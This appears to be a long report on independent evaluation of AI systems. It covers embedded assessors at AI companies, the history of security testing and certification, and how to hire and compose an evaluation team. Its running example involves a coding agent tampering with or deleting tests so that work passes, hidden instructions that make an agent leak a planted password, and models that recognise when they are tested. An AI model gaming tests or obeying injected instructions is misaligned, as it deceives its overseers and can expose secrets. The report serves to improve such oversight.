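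Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but investors can rely on their audits partly because a regulator can inspect the papers and punish bad work. No regulator can do this for METR's assessment, so readers must trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself describes as open to several interpretations.

In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says it is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

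| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information, though it can't veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; also what staff say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

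Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. But the ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the benefit of being inside the company. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, the public may not hear of it.

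Critics concentrate on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

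The restriction on what staff say would trouble an auditor. Auditors collect formal written statements from a client's managers but can't treat these as sufficient evidence on their own, and they learn a lot from casual conversations with junior staff. Apollo can still use such a conversation as a lead and look for proof elsewhere. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

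Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an audit.

### Whether companies act on the findings

*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits can work only if the tests are rigorous and the results feed into decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that they do. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a safety hazard, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for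 significant risk.

For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the study found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as adding a safeguard, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Companies may have fixed other problems quietly, so the share they ignored is probably lower than 86%, but an outsider can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one case involved binding action. The study covers the period before evaluators moved into the companies' offices, so it can't show whether closer access will get a better response.

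Financial auditors have more leverage. If a company refuses to correct a material error, the auditor can issue an adverse or qualified opinion, which investors and regulators will see. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. The AI company would have to answer each finding in writing. The evaluator would retest the fix and check that it hadn't caused related problems, and any unresolved issue would stay visible in the record.

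A company can write these terms into the contract for the coding agent's evaluation before work begins. Each serious finding would then have a named responsible manager, a deadline and a retest by the evaluators who found it. The agent would not get access to the repository until the evaluators had confirmed the fix or a senior manager had accepted the risk in writing.

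## How software security became a profession

A company that writes such terms into a contract still has to find evaluators who can meet them, and it may have no one on staff who can judge the candidates. Buyers of computer security have had this problem since the 1970s. Governments, companies and the testers themselves have tried several ways to show which testers can be trusted, and people working on AI evaluation now have to choose among much the same options.

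Two sociologists help explain how those attempts turned out. Harold Wilensky's *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) describes the usual steps by which an occupation becomes a profession: people begin to do the work full-time, set up training, form an association, win legal protection such as a licence, and adopt a formal code of ethics. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) argues that a sequence like this leaves out competition between occupations. In Abbott's account, occupations compete for control of particular tasks by trying to persuade employers, the public and legislators that their knowledge suits those tasks best.

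### Tiger teams and rated computers

In the 1960s, computers began to serve several people at once, so one user's program might be able to read another's secrets. The US government had "tiger teams" try to break into these systems with permission. An Air Force panel reported in 1972 that the teams had succeeded every time, as MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

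Break-ins helped settle arguments with manufacturers. Honeywell at first turned down an Air Force proposal to strengthen its Multics operating system, saying it was already secure enough. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, describe the test they ran to provide evidence. They planted a hidden but harmless way in on the computer used to develop Multics, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the testers published their report, even though the report contained a hint. The improved Multics that followed earned the third-highest of seven government security ratings in 1985.

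A tiger team could show that a system was unsafe, but not that it was safe. The 1972 panel thought patching the holes was probably futile and wanted a new kind of operating system with a small, checkable core. The Air Force ended its computer security work in 1976, and the wider effort never produced a computer that anyone could prove secure.

The government also tried rating commercial systems against security criteria it published in 1983, known as the Orange Book. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021), a history of American military computer security, recounts that the evaluations were slow and expensive, and that each new kind of product needed a new interpretation of the criteria. Many buyers, including parts of the Defense Department, didn't ask for high ratings. In 1987 the government ordered agencies to use only systems rated C2 or better for national security information by 1992. The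 order seems to have raised standards across the market. But C2 was only the third-lowest rating, few buyers asked for more than the order required, and the staff who ran networks didn't know how to build a secure one out of rated parts.

Product ratings are still slow. In a 2021 survey cited by the UK government, certification under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many firms. A vendor could replace the model behind a coding agent twice in that time. This is a good reason to put more effort into vouching for testers, who can move on to the next version.

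### Hackers who published their findings

By the 1990s, many of the people who knew most about breaking into computers had taught themselves, and some had broken the law. *From subversives to CEOs* (Goerzen and Coleman) describes how they became employable. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish a security flaw in full. The official response team at Carnegie Mellon University issued vaguer warnings, sometimes with details removed. On Bugtraq, people writing from NASA addresses discussed flaws with underground hackers. Supporters said full disclosure helped administrators protect their systems, while opponents said it helped attackers.

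Researchers without credentials could be taken seriously if they published their attacks, because readers could try an attack without knowing where its author had studied. Publication also embarrassed manufacturers. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. That summer, some of its employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of its fiercest critics. One critic called the dinner a good first effort, but another said he had nearly walked out. By 2002 Bill Gates had made security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft later hired people from the hacker scene.

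*Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's full history, draws on archives and dozens of interviews. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of the period, praises it on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Former hackers may still give their own campaign too much credit. The Code Red and Nimda worms, which spread through Microsoft's software in 2001 and cost its customers a great deal of money, must also have influenced Gates.

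Publishing a clever attack didn't prove that someone was honest. Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, complained in a USENIX piece (2000) that most criminal hackers who "went legit" did so for the money. Buyers also had little idea what a test was worth. *Plenty of Options*, in Dr. Dobb's, reported that IBM charged $15,000 to $200,000 for "ethical hacking", while a firm called Rent-A-Hacker would assess a website for $1,400.

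One solution was to test the testers. In a 1994 message to Bugtraq, the systems administrator John Rouillard described being hired to put traps into bugs before a tiger team arrived. The team's report omitted these bugs, although his logs showed that somebody had used one. A member of the team turned out to have been "less than honest" about what he had found.

The company with the coding agent could do the same before outsiders test the agent's permissions. It would leave three known weaknesses in the copied repository and log any use of them. The company should doubt the testers' skill if they miss all three, and their honesty or note-taking if the logs show that they used a weakness but didn't report it.

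### A certificate for employers who can't judge

An employer with no security staff can't check whether an attack posted on Bugtraq works. In 1994 the nonprofit (ISC)² introduced the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) qualification, which requires several years' experience and a written exam on subjects from cryptography to the physical security of buildings. The US Defense Department later made qualifications such as the CISSP a condition of some jobs.

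The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013) concluded that security qualifications especially help small organisations with no expert to do the hiring. Some workshop participants regarded the CISSP as evidence of a minimum level of knowledge. Others pointed out that many excellent candidates didn't have it, and a few said they sometimes left their certificates off their CVs.

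An exam can help an employer choose better candidates and still certify many people who can't do the job. Suppose 100 people apply to join an evaluation team and 30 of them could do the job well. An exam passes 80% of those 30 and 30% of the other 70, which makes 24 capable people and 21 others. An employer who picks at random from those who passed has a 53% chance of getting someone capable, up from 30%. But nearly half of the people with the certificate can't do the job, and six capable applicants failed and lost their chance. A written exam in AI evaluation might easily perform like this, because someone could learn the names of all the known attacks without having read an agent's transcript.

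### Security teams inside companies

In early 2002 Microsoft halted most work on Windows for about two months to train its developers in security and review their code. By 2004 it had made a Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products. Developers had to consider possible attacks while designing a product, and security specialists reviewed it before release. These requirements addressed a weakness of full disclosure, under which people found most flaws after customers had installed the software. They also gave security specialists permanent jobs and some influence over what the company shipped.

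The company still decided which flaws justified a delay, and customers couldn't see how. AI developers also decide which of their own evaluation teams' findings justify a delay, without customers seeing how. Votipka and colleagues found that staff testers may also see a narrower range of flaws than independent hackers do.

Organisations also tend to undervalue maintenance. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* finds that the US military gave more prestige to people who attacked networks or fought off intruders than to those who installed patches and managed passwords, even though the networks depended on both. An AI evaluation team could make the same mistake by celebrating the person who finds a spectacular jailbreak and overlooking the engineer who discovers that a fifth of the test tasks are broken.

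### Paying for bugs

Under a bug bounty, a company pays the first person to report a valid flaw, whatever their qualifications. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995, and hackers helped develop later programmes, as Coleman and Goerzen note in *Anti Security*. When the Defense Department tried a bounty in 2016, more than 1,400 people registered and found 138 valid flaws in under a month. It has since paid the companies Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Synack for continuing tests, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum.

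Bounties also gave testers clear permission. One journalist had to sign an authorisation, known in the trade as a "get out of jail free card", before a company would test his server (CSO Magazine, 2003). The company assumed that he had the right to authorise the test.

If nobody finds anything, a bounty is only weak evidence that a system is secure, because the hunters may have spent their time on something that paid better. Bounties also don't pay for a careful record of 300 failed attempts, which an evaluator needs to put an upper limit on a failure rate. Somebody also has to sort through the reports. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless submissions, many of them written by AI.

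An AI bounty also needs a rule for attacks that work only some of the time. Suppose the company offers to pay for any hidden instruction that makes the coding agent reveal a planted password in at least 3 of 10 fresh runs. An attack that works half the time would qualify about 95% of the time. One that works a fifth of the time would qualify only about 32% of the time, but it is still dangerous because a real attacker can keep trying. Requiring only 1 success in 10 runs would raise that to 89%, but the company would also pay for many attacks that hardly ever work.

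### Practical exams and approved firms

Offensive Security introduced a more practical qualification in the 2000s, the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP). Candidates have about 24 hours to break into several computers on a private network, and another 24 to write a report. The OSCP shows employers that the holder has carried out real attacks, which the CISSP doesn't. But the examiners choose what to test and make sure there are flaws to find. A tester working for a client may find no flaws in a week, and then has to explain what that means. The examiners also have to keep replacing the computers, because candidates share the solutions.

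Companies usually hire a testing firm, so Britain began to approve firms as well as individuals. Under the CHECK scheme, a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ approves firms to test sensitive government systems. Team leaders must pass an exam and hold a security clearance. In 2006 the testing industry set up CREST, a nonprofit that offers private buyers something similar. It reviews a firm's methods and handling of clients' data, and examines individual testers.

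Approving a firm gives buyers some protection that certifying an individual can't, because a firm that mishandles a client's secrets can lose its status and much of its business. Approval doesn't guarantee that every test is thorough. Smaller firms may struggle with the fees and paperwork, and an industry body has to police the firms that fund it. In 2020, leaked training notes from a member firm appeared to contain help with CREST's exams, and CREST opened an investigation.

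Abbott's theory helps explain the success of CHECK. The government was a big enough customer to reserve its own work for approved firms, so Parliament never had to pass a law about who could call themselves a penetration tester. Governments that buy AI agents could likewise create a market for approved evaluators without waiting for legislation.

### When to make an occupation a profession

By 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security had paid for a National Research Council study of whether to make cybersecurity a formal profession. The study's committee held three workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view". It concluded that cybersecurity was too broad to treat as a single profession and was changing too fast for rigid requirements. It recommended formal status for a particular cybersecurity occupation only if the work was well defined, the workforce had a deficiency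 that formal status could fix, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

Most of the committee's tests apply directly to AI evaluation:

| What the committee looked for | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stable knowledge and skills | Yes for statistics and record-keeping; no for getting the best out of a new model |
| Stable roles, distinct from other occupations | No; people still use "audit", "red teaming" and "evaluation" for different kinds of work |
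| Well-defined career ladders | No; there is no standard way in |
| Agreed ethical standards | Not yet; the British government has asked a consortium to develop a voluntary code |
| Credible evidence of a deficiency | Strong for independence and accountability; weaker for skill, which nobody seems to have measured |

An occupation doesn't have to meet every test, but AI evaluation clearly meets only the last, and only in part. The committee also wanted a convincing argument that formal status would fix each deficiency. An exam could address a lack of statistical skill, but not Anthropic's right to redact the evidence behind METR's conclusions, which needs better contracts or a law.

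The committee suggested three questions for weighing benefits against drawbacks. The first is whether better quality is worth the loss of people who can't or won't qualify. In AI evaluation the loss could be serious, because the field is short of people and wants to recruit from other professions. An experimental psychologist might not spend a year qualifying for a job that may have changed a lot by then.

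The committee also asked whether the information a certificate gives about candidates outweighs the false certainty it can create, and whether a standard will be out of date by the time everyone agrees on it. An exam written in early 2025 would probably have had little on models that recognise when they are being tested. The committee advised examining fundamentals, dividing the field into narrow specialities and making people requalify periodically. For an AI evaluator, the fundamentals might include working out how much can be concluded from 300 runs without a failure, a calculation that will be the same for next year's models.

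The committee found a compelling and widely accepted case for professionalizing only one job, digital forensics for use in court. The work was fairly narrow, and law and procedure defined much of it. Even so, two federal agencies had opposite policies on certification. One wanted all its forensic experts certified to make them more credible as witnesses. The other discouraged certification because a good expert might fail the exam, and a lawyer could then bring up the failure in court.

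The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is probably an audit of whether a developer has kept its published promises, since those promises define much of the work. Judging whether a new model could escape human control is much further from meeting the criteria.

The committee based its advice on experience and argument. Nobody at the workshops raised the subject of how to assess people's performance, so the committee didn't consider it and had no measurements showing whether certified workers did a better job.

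The UK Cyber Security Council, launched in 2021, set a common standard of competence and commitment for the whole field, with separate specialisms such as security testing. It can award chartered status, as bodies for engineers and accountants do. According to the UK government, one purpose was to remedy the lack of universal professional standards. An employer who has never heard of the OSCP can look for a title from the council. Most jobs don't require these titles, and the council is too new for anyone to know whether people who hold them do better work.

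The British standard arrived more than 25 years after the CISSP and about 15 years after CREST. Security followed Wilensky's steps only loosely. Full-time work came first, but (ISC)² had a code of ethics early, and security never got general licensing. The government would like AI assurance to become a profession too, but thinks it may be too early to set up a regulated body.

### The exam that 81 people took

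Software engineers in the United States seemed to have an easier route, because every state already licensed professional engineers. In the late 1990s the Texas licensing board asked two computing societies to help with an exam for software engineers. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. In June 2000 it left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing. Communications of the ACM explained that the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, and that nobody knew enough to make that promise.

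Nancy Leveson, a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, and John Knight led an ACM task force on software that could endanger lives. It unanimously opposed licensing such software's developers as professional engineers. Knight and Leveson gave its reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed*, in Communications of the ACM:

- Candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would leave less time for computing.
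- Legal challenges had forced the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, which are a poor way to test judgement about safety.
- Updating an exam typically took three years.
- Most states exempted people who worked for a company, so almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software could ignore the requirement.
- Licensed engineers could face malpractice suits, and courts and insurers might then decide what counted as good practice.

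The supporters carried on, and ten licensing boards backed a new software engineering exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Engineering societies developed the exam with the Texas board. It was first given in 2013, and only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) had 19 candidates registered for April 2018 and dropped the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

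Hardly anyone needed to pass the exam, since employers were happy to hire programmers without a licence, so these numbers don't show how good the exam was. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, still favours licensing, but he agrees that it is nearly pointless unless a law reserves some of the work for licence holders. He would test what people can do instead of what they know, because much of a developer's knowledge goes out of date within a few years. He also expects some employers to resist, because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit. For the same reason, a licence might strengthen the position of an AI company's own evaluators, if they could lose it for approving a dangerous model.

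Engineers also fought over the title "software engineer". A Canadian engineering council sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for using it in a degree programme outside the engineering department, and the university gave up the term, according to IT Business' *Who are you calling a software engineer*. In Abbott's terms, this was an attempt to control the work by controlling the title. It had little effect on the work, because people without the title kept writing software.

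An exam for AI evaluators could attract few candidates unless an employer or a law requires it. The Illinois audits could create demand for the exam from 2028 if the state specifies who may sign them. Accountants would have an advantage in arguing for that role because legislators already rely on them to sign audits. Security testers and former AI company staff could point to the problems they have found. If Abbott is right, the work will go to the most persuasive group, which may not be the best at finding dangerous behaviour.

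### A few owners control the targets

Security testers and AI evaluators both face people trying to defeat the safeguards, and both work on technology that changes faster than any syllabus. Neither can prove that a complex system is safe. Security's experience is therefore a good guide to the weaknesses of exams and ratings, but a less reliable one to how AI evaluators will learn their trade or earn trust.

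In 1997 anyone could buy a copy of Windows NT, attack it at home and publish the results. Hackers had products from hundreds of companies to practise on, and the copies stayed the same until their owners updated them. Newcomers to AI evaluation can do some of this by downloading Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, or by paying a few dollars to attack a publicly available one. But only a few companies have the strongest unreleased models, the versions without safeguards and the full record of a model's reasoning, and they decide who may see them. Less advanced companies can be just as reluctant to share access. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often struggle to get the information they need, partly because clients worry about confidentiality.

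This makes it harder for AI evaluators to gain respect the way the hackers did. A sceptic could test Allison's password tool against another copy of Windows NT, but can't check METR's findings about Anthropic without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Readers have to trust the evaluator, which is an argument for some kind of formal recognition earlier than in security.

Formal recognition could also give developers more power. If a certificate required two years' experience with frontier models, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would largely decide who could qualify, because candidates would need their permission to get that experience. An exam based on downloadable models would avoid this, but it would be a weaker test of how candidates would cope with the most capable systems. Government institutes could help by negotiating access to retired frontier models and their reasoning, and letting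 newcomers practise on them.

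## Hiring evaluators and composing a team

No certificate yet shows who can evaluate an AI system, so the company with the coding agent has to judge the candidates itself. It can work in four steps:

1. Break the evaluation into pieces of work that one person can do.
2. Decide which skills somebody must have on the first day and which the team can teach.
3. Choose selection methods that measure the first-day skills.
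4. Check the team for gaps and shared blind spots.

### From tasks to first-day skills

"Probing the system" is too broad for a job advertisement because it includes installing the agent in a copied repository, attacking it with hidden instructions and getting its best performance, and few people can do all three. The employer should break this task into its parts, and do the same for the other four tasks: working out what could go wrong, designing the test, judging the evidence and reporting it.

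A skill belongs on the first-day list if it takes years to learn, or if nobody would notice a beginner's mistakes. Only one member of the team needs to have it. For the coding agent, the list might be:

- tracing how a complex system could cause harm
- designing a controlled trial and analysing the results
- breaking into software
- running current AI agents and finding out why a run failed
- keeping and weighing evidence so that an outsider can check the conclusion

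The rest of the team can learn from colleagues how agents cheat and how the company reviews code. Similarly, historians who were good at reading documents from a period they barely knew lacked only the facts.

Some employers already make this distinction. In an advertisement for an infrastructure engineer, METR (2026) requires at least eight years' work with cloud systems but lists "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" only as nice to have. In a 2024 advertisement on Jobijoba, apparently from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the employer expected experts in both machine learning and a particular risk to be rare, and invited people with expertise in either to apply. AISI's 2026 advertisement for its *Misuse Red Team* is less open to outsiders. AISI doesn't expect one applicant to have everything on the list, but the list begins with hands-on language model research and published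 papers. Experience of red teaming "any kind of system" is an extra.

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each they need or how to apply them. A few hours of a lawyer's time would probably cover the legal part of evaluating the coding agent, but an audit under the Illinois law would need a lawyer on the team.

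### What AI agents leave for people to do

AI agents can already do some of the work on that list. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each model proposed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate AI coder ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same AI coder, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

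Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

But every task in TasteVal came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the result wasn't statistically significant. The team testing the coding agent has no such score. It has to decide what counts as tampering, and nobody can tell it the true rate of tampering. TasteVal also didn't test whether models can pick problems worth solving, which is a large part of hazard analysis.

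The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

This weakness could easily mislead an evaluation team. Suppose an AI assistant tries 20 wordings of the coding agent's instructions, with 300 independent runs of each, and the agent tampers in 2% of runs whatever the wording. Each wording would produce 6 cases of tampering on average, but there is about a 57% chance that at least one would produce 11 or more. If the assistant reports that wording as a trigger for tampering, it has found only chance variation, and someone on the team has to know to test that wording again.

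An employer should therefore give less weight to how fast candidates can write and run tests, and more to whether they can define what to measure, recognise noise and check an AI's work. METR still puts running research projects and software engineering ahead of research science in the advertisement for its evaluation team. That may be right for an organisation that already has its tests and must run them on each new model. The employer should also review this list of skills whenever it hires, because at the current pace models may match experts in some of them within a year.

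### What predicts good work

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain what their 2022 summary of decades of hiring research means for employers. For each selection method, they give the average correlation between candidates' scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

An employer can estimate the expected gain in job performance from a selection method by multiplying the method's correlation with performance by the average score of the people hired, measured in standard deviations above the applicant mean. If 100 people apply for ten jobs and their scores follow a bell curve, the best ten will average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a common standard,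 have a correlation of 0.42, so the expected gain is 0.42 × 1.755 = 0.74 standard deviations. The average hire would then perform as well as an applicant at the 77th percentile.

| Selection method | Average correlation with performance | Expected gain from hiring the best 10 of 100 | Gain if the method works unusually badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
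| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

The last column uses a correlation that the method exceeds in about nine settings out of ten. Structured interviews have the highest average correlation, but it varies a lot between settings, mostly from 0.18 to 0.66. A cautious employer might prefer a knowledge test or a work sample, in which candidates do a piece of the job.

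Years of experience are nearly useless for ranking candidates, which fits what Bonner and Lewis found about auditors. A minimum such as METR's eight years may still screen out people who have never run a large system.

The number of applicants matters as much as the selection method. If 20 people apply for the ten jobs, the best ten will average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and a structured interview will gain 0.34. A work sample with 100 applicants gains more, so an employer who can recruit from five professions has an advantage over one who recruits from a single field.

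Using an interview and a work sample together also helps. If their scores correlate at 0.3, which is only an assumption, averaging them raises the expected gain to about 0.82. Combining them may also make the team less uniform. In American data, white candidates outscore Black candidates by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples, but by only 0.23 on structured interviews.

Older textbooks give higher figures, including 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for tests of general mental ability. Researchers had adjusted these figures upward because people who get hired differ less from one another than applicants do, which makes a test look less predictive than it is. But about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, who had almost never got their jobs through the test in question, so the adjustment was too large. The figure for mental ability tests is now 0.31, and 0.23 in studies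 from this century. Sackett and colleagues still consider these tests the best available predictor of how well people learn in training, though nobody has yet rechecked that evidence for the same error.

All these figures come from other jobs, and nobody appears to have validated any of the methods for AI evaluators. The studies also measured overall job performance, often without defining it. A manager who wants to deploy an agent quickly may give a low rating to an evaluator who finds a good reason to wait.

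An employer could check its hiring methods by comparing each new evaluator's selection score with the number of planted cases of cheating they later catch. But the employer would need about 70 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33. That is twice METR's entire staff in August 2026, so organisations would have to pool their results.

### A planted report as a work sample

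Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs where people learn the necessary skills after they are hired. A team that tested candidates' knowledge of AI agents would reject an experimental psychologist for not knowing things it could teach. The hiring exercise should give candidates those facts and test how they use them.

For the coding agent, the employer could write a short, deliberately flawed evaluation report. It states that the agent never tampered with a test in 300 runs, concludes that the true rate is below 1%, and recommends giving the agent access. Candidates also receive a spreadsheet of the results, transcripts of 12 runs that the report excluded, and a one-page briefing on how coding agents work and cheat. They have 90 minutes to write a one-page memo to the head of engineering.

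| Planted flaw | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 runs are ten runs each of 30 scenarios | Says the runs are not independent | Also says the true rate could be well above 1% |
| Only edits to test files counted as tampering | Names another way to tamper | Also asks for a fresh count from the transcripts |
| The report excludes 12 further runs as "technical failures" | Questions the exclusions | Finds the three transcripts in which the agent deleted a test before the crash |
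| The vendor has replaced the version tested | Notices the change | Limits the result to the old version and asks for a new trial |
| The report multiplies the miss rates of two safeguards | Doubts that they fail independently | Proposes showing both the same changes |
| The vendor chose the scenarios | Notices the vendor's role | Suggests what the vendor may have left out |

A candidate can earn four more points, for a total of 16, by making a recommendation that a manager could act on. The report also has two sound features that may look suspicious: the team wrote new bugs instead of using real ones from a public project, and the people reading the transcripts didn't know which model they came from. A candidate loses a point for condemning either, because an evaluator who objects to sound methods as well as flawed ones is little help to a manager.

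The checklist in *Audit Cards* is a good source of further flaws. It covers whether a report states its assumptions and limitations, what access the evaluators had, and how they were chosen and paid. How evaluators were chosen and paid was the least reported of these, with an average score of 0.15 out of 2 across the 20 evaluation reports the paper examined.

Two people should mark each memo without knowing who wrote it. Before using the exercise, the employer should try it on a few experienced evaluators and on colleagues who have never evaluated anything. If both groups do equally well, the exercise isn't measuring skill at evaluation. The employer should also try the exercise on a current AI model, which may find most of the flaws.

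Adding a half-hour second part to the exercise is better than banning AI, which would make the exercise less like the job. In this part, candidates receive an AI-written review of the same report and say which parts of the review they would rely on. The review contains one false objection and does not mention the three deleted tests.

A written exercise can't show whether a candidate will give bad news to someone who doesn't want it, but in a structured interview the interviewer can at least say, "Tell me about a time when you found a serious problem in work that someone senior wanted to release." An answer scores highly if the candidate describes the evidence, whom they told and what happened when that person objected, and poorly if the candidate mentioned the problem once and did not pursue it.

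### How evaluation organisations hire

According to METR's *Careers* page, candidates usually go through some combination of a coding test, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. METR pays for the work tests and the trial. AISI's *Careers* page describes one or two skills assessments for technical roles, such as a take-home coding test, followed by two to four interviews. The hiring process described in *Research Scientist*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, begins with a 72-minute programming assessment.

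These organisations rely heavily on work samples, as the research recommends. None has said publicly whether it asks every candidate the same interview questions. That consistency is much of the difference between structured interviews, which have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, and unstructured ones, which have a correlation of 0.19. An earlier AISI advertisement, *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, did at least list twelve areas for interviewers to assess, including choosing research problems, written communication and learning through coaching.

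Starting with a coding test makes sense for engineers. For roles that involve designing the trial or judging the evidence, it could eliminate the psychologists and auditors the employer hoped to attract. The planted report could come first for those roles, but marking it takes a lot of time. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every one of 100 memos, they will need about 67 hours in total.

Long trials also put off people who already have a career. METR's general application form, which dates from 2023, describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks, and few forensic examiners could take that much time off to try a new profession. The two-day trial is much easier to fit in. Security vetting further limits the field, since some of AISI's roles need a clearance that usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten.

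### Five people for five tasks

A small team for the coding agent could consist of these five people:

| Member | What could go wrong | Test design | Probing | Judging evidence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Leads | | | Helps | Helps |
| Experimental psychologist with strong statistics | | Leads | | Helps | |
| Penetration tester | Helps | | Leads | | |
| AI engineer | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | |
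| Technology auditor | | | | Leads | Leads |

At least two people work on every task. The auditor leads the judging of the evidence because they didn't design the trial or carry out the attacks, so they have no work of their own to defend. Nobody has tested whether this mix does better than five AI engineers. It might, because each member leads work closely related to their old job and the AI engineer can supply what they don't know.

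The employer can look for gaps by imagining the team without each member in turn. Without the AI engineer, every task is still assigned to someone, but nobody left has much experience with AI agents. The penetration tester should therefore learn to run the agent early, and a second AI engineer is the obvious sixth hire. The team also has no one who works with the company's code every day, so one of the reviewers who will approve the agent's changes could join for the hazard analysis.

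The five needn't all work for the same organisation. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes generating facts, for example by attacking a system, from assessing risk using all the available evidence. Buck thinks these plausibly require very different skills, and sees little benefit in having penetration testers at the organisation that makes the overall assessment. So the company could hire the penetration tester for two weeks and keep the auditor throughout.

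### When evaluators and developers know one another

The AI engineer is the team member most likely to come from an AI company, perhaps even the agent's vendor. Evaluators often have this background. AISI advertises that its staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Miles Brundage, who directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used to lead policy research at OpenAI (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Evaluators also recruit through people they know. METR offered $21,000 for a referral in its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertisement.

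Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology about "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups share friends, colleagues and ideas about which risks matter, and this could produce a "monoculture". Evaluators who all worry about AI escaping human control might test for that thoroughly but do little to check whether an agent leaks customers' passwords. They might also find it hard to accuse a former colleague of carelessness.

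The usual argument for hiring evaluators who have worked with the systems they will assess is that few other people know enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for embedded evaluators to examine how developers monitor their own AI agents and control what those agents may do. Someone who has worked with such monitoring and controls will know which records to ask for and which reassurances to doubt.

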